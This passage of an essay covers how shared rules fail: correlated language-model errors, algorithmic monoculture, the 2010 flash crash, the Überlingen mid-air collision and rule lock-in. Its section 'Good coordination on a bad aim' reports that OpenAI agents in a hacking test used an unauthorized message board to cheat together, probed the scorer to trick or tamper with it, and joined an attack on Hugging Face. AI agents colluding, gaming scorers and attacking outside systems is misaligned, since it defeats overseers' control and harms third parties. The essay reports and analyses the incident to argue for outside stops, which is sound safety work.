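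The Muse delay, like the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, supports his claim that a company can hold back without a common rule. His approach works best when an unsafe product would mainly hurt the company that sells it, through lost customers or lawsuits. It is less convincing for a disaster that would harm millions of people who never bought the product, because the company would bear only a small part of the loss.

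Others suspect the companies' motives. Berkowitz reported that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the rules for everyone under a waiver from competition law.

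This charge is weaker against embedded evaluators, because so far the companies that proposed them bear the inconvenience and smaller rivals have to do nothing. It is stronger against the planned standards body, whose three founders would help decide which models count as frontier models and which auditors may examine them. Developers of open models might avoid the body's tests at first, but they would have little say in the standards they could later have to meet.

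## When does a shared rule fail even though everyone follows it?

A shared rule can do harm even when nobody cheats, free-rides or games its threshold. The parties may all rely on the same faulty test, act at the same moment, or follow two conflicting rules. The rule may also be out of date or serve a bad purpose. Penalties for breaking the rule don't help in these cases, because nobody is breaking it.

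### A shared blind spot

In the earlier example, six developers' tests each miss 10% of dangerous models. If the tests are independent, all six miss the same model only once per million dangerous models, but if they are copies of one test, all six miss the same 10%.

Real tests probably overlap partly in what they miss, and even a partial overlap removes most of the benefit of running several. If 5% of dangerous models get past every test because of a weakness nobody has thought of, and each test independently misses another 5% or so, then six tests together miss about 5% of dangerous models, and sixty tests would miss about the same share.

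Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
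|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Switching to another firm's model may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

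Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging agreement between models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer to one question, and 36 did so on six more, but flaws in the test questions caused some of this agreement.

The figures also leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters more for a safety test. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by measuring, among cases in which at least one model is wrong, the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, this share is at most about 5% if their errors are independent, and 100% if they always answer identically.

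Shared errors are a particular problem when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. A developer could miss a danger for the same reason if it uses a model closely related to the one being tested to grade a safety test.

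#### When the shared method is better

A common method can make decisions worse even if it has no special blind spot and is more accurate than the methods it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one applicant. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own staff or an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant still available.

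If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If they rank applicants separately, the second firm may spot a strong applicant whom the first overlooked. Suppose there are three applicants, each firm cares only about hiring the best one, and a ranking becomes half as likely with each additional pair of applicants it puts in the wrong order. A firm's staff then put the best applicant first 57% of the time. Suppose the algorithm makes the same kinds of error slightly less often and puts the best applicant first 60% of the time.

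| Your ranking | Rival's ranking | Your chance of hiring the best applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Staff | 44.2% |
| Algorithm | Staff | 46.2% |
| Staff | Algorithm | 43.2% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 43.7% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, but when both use it, both do worse than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, although each firm loses only half a percentage point. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market of this kind and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. This finding is less reassuring for safety tests, where one missed danger may outweigh many good decisions.

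Individuals can also suffer even when the average result is good. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants independently at random. Good screening would produce part of this difference, since every firm should turn down an unsuitable applicant. But a suitable applicant whom the models all misjudge in the same way would also get no interviews.

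Developers can reduce the risk of a shared blind spot by using varied tests, even if some are less accurate. Two unrelated tests that each miss 25% of dangerous models together miss 6.25%, whereas six copies of a test that misses 10% still miss 10%. However, if each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models, two unrelated tests stop almost 10% of them. Outsiders also have to check several methods instead of one.

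### Everyone acts at once

A trading firm that stops trading when prices look wrong protects itself against bad data. If most firms do so at the same moment, sellers have nobody to sell to. The SEC, the US stock market regulator, said many of the firms that normally supply the market with offers to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pull back or shut down when prices moved unusually. This contributed to the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

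According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began an automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Such a rule normally keeps a large seller from swamping a market, but high volume does not always mean there are many buyers. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume can double without any new demand, and the program then sells twice as fast.

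The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders kept trading the same way as prices fell. These traders and the slower market makers normally kept their positions small, and together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale.

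The trouble spread to individual shares and funds. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, and some shares sold for a penny or for $100,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Most prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m.

Identical thresholds are dangerous because they can make everyone withdraw at once. Suppose ten firms are each willing to buy 100 contracts, and someone wants to sell 600. If one firm withdraws, the other nine could still buy all 600. If all ten withdraw when the price falls by 5%, nobody is left to buy. If their thresholds are instead spaced evenly from 2% to 11%, only four firms withdraw after a 5% fall, and the other six can buy all 600. Staggered thresholds can still fail, because each withdrawal may push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

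#### What a circuit breaker changes

A circuit breaker stops and restarts trading for everyone at the same time. At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no order could go through until an auction set a new opening price. Prices then stabilized. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that the index contract rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

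The pause probably helped because a firm takes a risk if it returns to a falling market alone. Like a developer in an assurance game, each firm needs some confidence that others will join it. Restarting together makes it more likely that others will, and an auction lets buyers gather before anyone trades.

The SEC and the stock exchanges then worked out a similar rule for individual shares, under which trading in a share would stop for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The pause has to cover all exchanges, because sellers can otherwise move to one that is still open. Regulators said in their preliminary findings that a slowdown on only one exchange may have made the crash worse (Euromoney, *FX comment*, 2010).

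Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, found that trading pauses tend to interrupt price trends and help traders work out what a share is worth, but do not calm the market. Traders also behave differently just because a pause is possible. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

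AI agents could cause similar trouble with much simpler rules. If a shared server fails and every agent retries after exactly one minute, together they may overload it again. Random waiting times, which also break ties between two robots in a corridor, would spread out the agents' retries. Developers might need to stagger their actions too. Suppose a rule required all of them to withdraw any model with a newly discovered flaw, and all their models had it. A hospital that relied on one model and kept another as a backup could lose both on the same day.

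### Two rules with no order of precedence

Two good rules can be dangerous together if nobody has said which takes priority. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet were approaching each other at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller in Zurich was also directing both crews.

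*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision. At 21:34:49, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system said "climb", but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The planes collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

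| | Boeing keeps to its assigned height | Boeing follows TCAS and descends |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | They move apart | Both descend |
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | They move apart | They move apart |

The Tupolev's crew had reason to think they were following the rules. Their operating manual gave the controller the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and BFU found that the regulations on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but he did not take in the message.

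BFU also found failures unrelated to the order of the rules. One controller was doing the work of several while a colleague rested, a visual collision warning was out of service, and controllers at a neighbouring centre saw the danger but could not get through by phone. With more staff or working equipment, the two rules might not have conflicted that night.

BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following TCAS would be too dangerous. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, the international aviation body now takes the same view. But a rule about which instruction takes priority works only if people remember it under pressure. In 2011, two planes near Bern passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. One crew had followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's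 instructions, according to a news report that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum.

The hospital robots could have the same problem. Suppose the hospital already has the rule "northbound backs out" and adds "a robot carrying blood goes first". A northbound robot with blood then meets a southbound robot without any. If the first robot's maker ranks urgency above direction and the second's ranks direction above urgency, both robots keep going and block each other. Developers' promises could conflict in the same way if they agree to let evaluators publish their findings promptly and also to keep a security flaw secret until everyone has fixed it.

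Ranking the rules in a single list avoids having to settle each conflict separately, which for ten rules could mean 45 pairs. But every new rule needs a place in the list, and every party has to use the same version.

### A rule nobody can leave alone

A shared rule works because everyone expects everyone else to follow it, which also makes it hard to abandon when it no longer fits. Suppose the hospital moves its loading bay, so that it would now be better for southbound robots to back out. Following the old rule together is worth 3 to each robot, following the new one together is worth 4, and a jam is worth 0. If a share q of the other robots has switched, switching is worthwhile only when

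4q > 3(1 − q), that is, q > 3/7.

So no maker should switch until it expects about 43% of the other robots to have switched, even if every maker prefers the new rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms are less likely to change gradually. In the example above, a firm that gives up the algorithm alone lowers its chance of hiring the best applicant from 43.7% to 43.2%, though both firms would reach 44.2% if they gave it up together.

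A committed minority can sometimes overturn a convention, but a planned change is safer when it is dangerous for people to follow different rules at the same time. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although drivers in neighbouring Norway and Finland kept to the right. No driver could have fixed this by switching sides alone, so the government moved all traffic to the right at a set time on 3 September that year.

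An expiry date forces the parties to reconsider a rule before it becomes entrenched. The SEC approved the 2010 trading pauses as a pilot (Federal Register, *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Trading Pauses*, 2010). AI safety rules that set a threshold based on training computation particularly need such a review, because training methods keep improving.

The parties also have to decide what happens if they can't agree on a replacement rule in time. A corridor rule should stay in force, because robots with no rule would jam. With a burdensome restriction, such as a pause on new models, either choice lets some developer get its way by delaying the talks. Delay helps a developer that wants to end the pause if the pause lapses automatically, and helps one that benefits from the pause if it continues automatically.

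### Good coordination on a bad aim

The methods that help agents cooperate work just as well when their aim is harmful. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software, with each agent in a separate environment. The agents found a way to exchange messages on an unauthorized board, and many used it to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face.

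Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that more than 50 agents had posted on the board within a few hours of the first message. In their written reasoning, agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others.

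The agents shared what they learned, built on one another's work and sometimes made sacrifices for the group. In a repeated dilemma or a shared fishery, this would look like admirable cooperation. No evidence shows that they had agreed on a written rule, but many acted as if they were following one, such as "share what works". They would probably have done less damage if they had cooperated less effectively.

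A vote among the agents might not have prevented the attack, since more than half of them joined it. Most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, so their agreement did not amount to 700 independent opinions. LessWrong's discussion of the report notes that at least one agent refused to take part after judging the activity malicious, but this did not stop the others.

The investigation was narrow. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and nearly all their data covered one week. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and the full extent of the break-in from the investigation. The investigators inferred the agents' motives largely from written reasoning, which may not fully reveal why a model acts as it does.

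When agents can coordinate, someone outside the group therefore needs to be able to halt them without their cooperation. One reason to halt them would be that they had started communicating through an unapproved channel, even if nobody yet knew what they were discussing. Rival developers also need an outside check, because they could use a safety agreement to keep prices high. Halting every agent in a hospital at once can itself cause harm, so the operator needs a plan to keep essential deliveries going.

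### Choosing safeguards

A rule with every possible safeguard might be too complicated for the parties to apply the same way. The corridor rule mainly needs an order of precedence and a review date, because a jam is easy to see and fix. Varied tests matter more in a rule for releasing AI models, because a developer may not be able to reverse a mistake.

| Failure | Early sign | Safeguard | Cost in simplicity |
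|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | The tests make the same mistakes on cases with known answers | Varied tests, including some from unrelated sources | Outsiders must check several methods, and false alarms may increase |
| Simultaneous action | Many parties have the same trigger and depend on the same market, server or supplier | Staggered action, or a common pause with a planned restart | Parties need different thresholds or delays, or someone must run the pause |
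| Conflicting rules | In a drill, two rules call for opposite actions | A stated order of precedence that everyone practises | Every new rule needs a place in the list, and every party must have the same list |
| Lock-in | Most parties would prefer another rule but will not switch alone | An expiry date and a common date for switching | The parties must review the rule regularly and agree on what happens if talks fail |
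| Bad aim | Agents use unapproved channels, or the group does well while outsiders are harmed | An outside stop | Someone must hold the power to stop the group, so the rule no longer runs with nobody in command |
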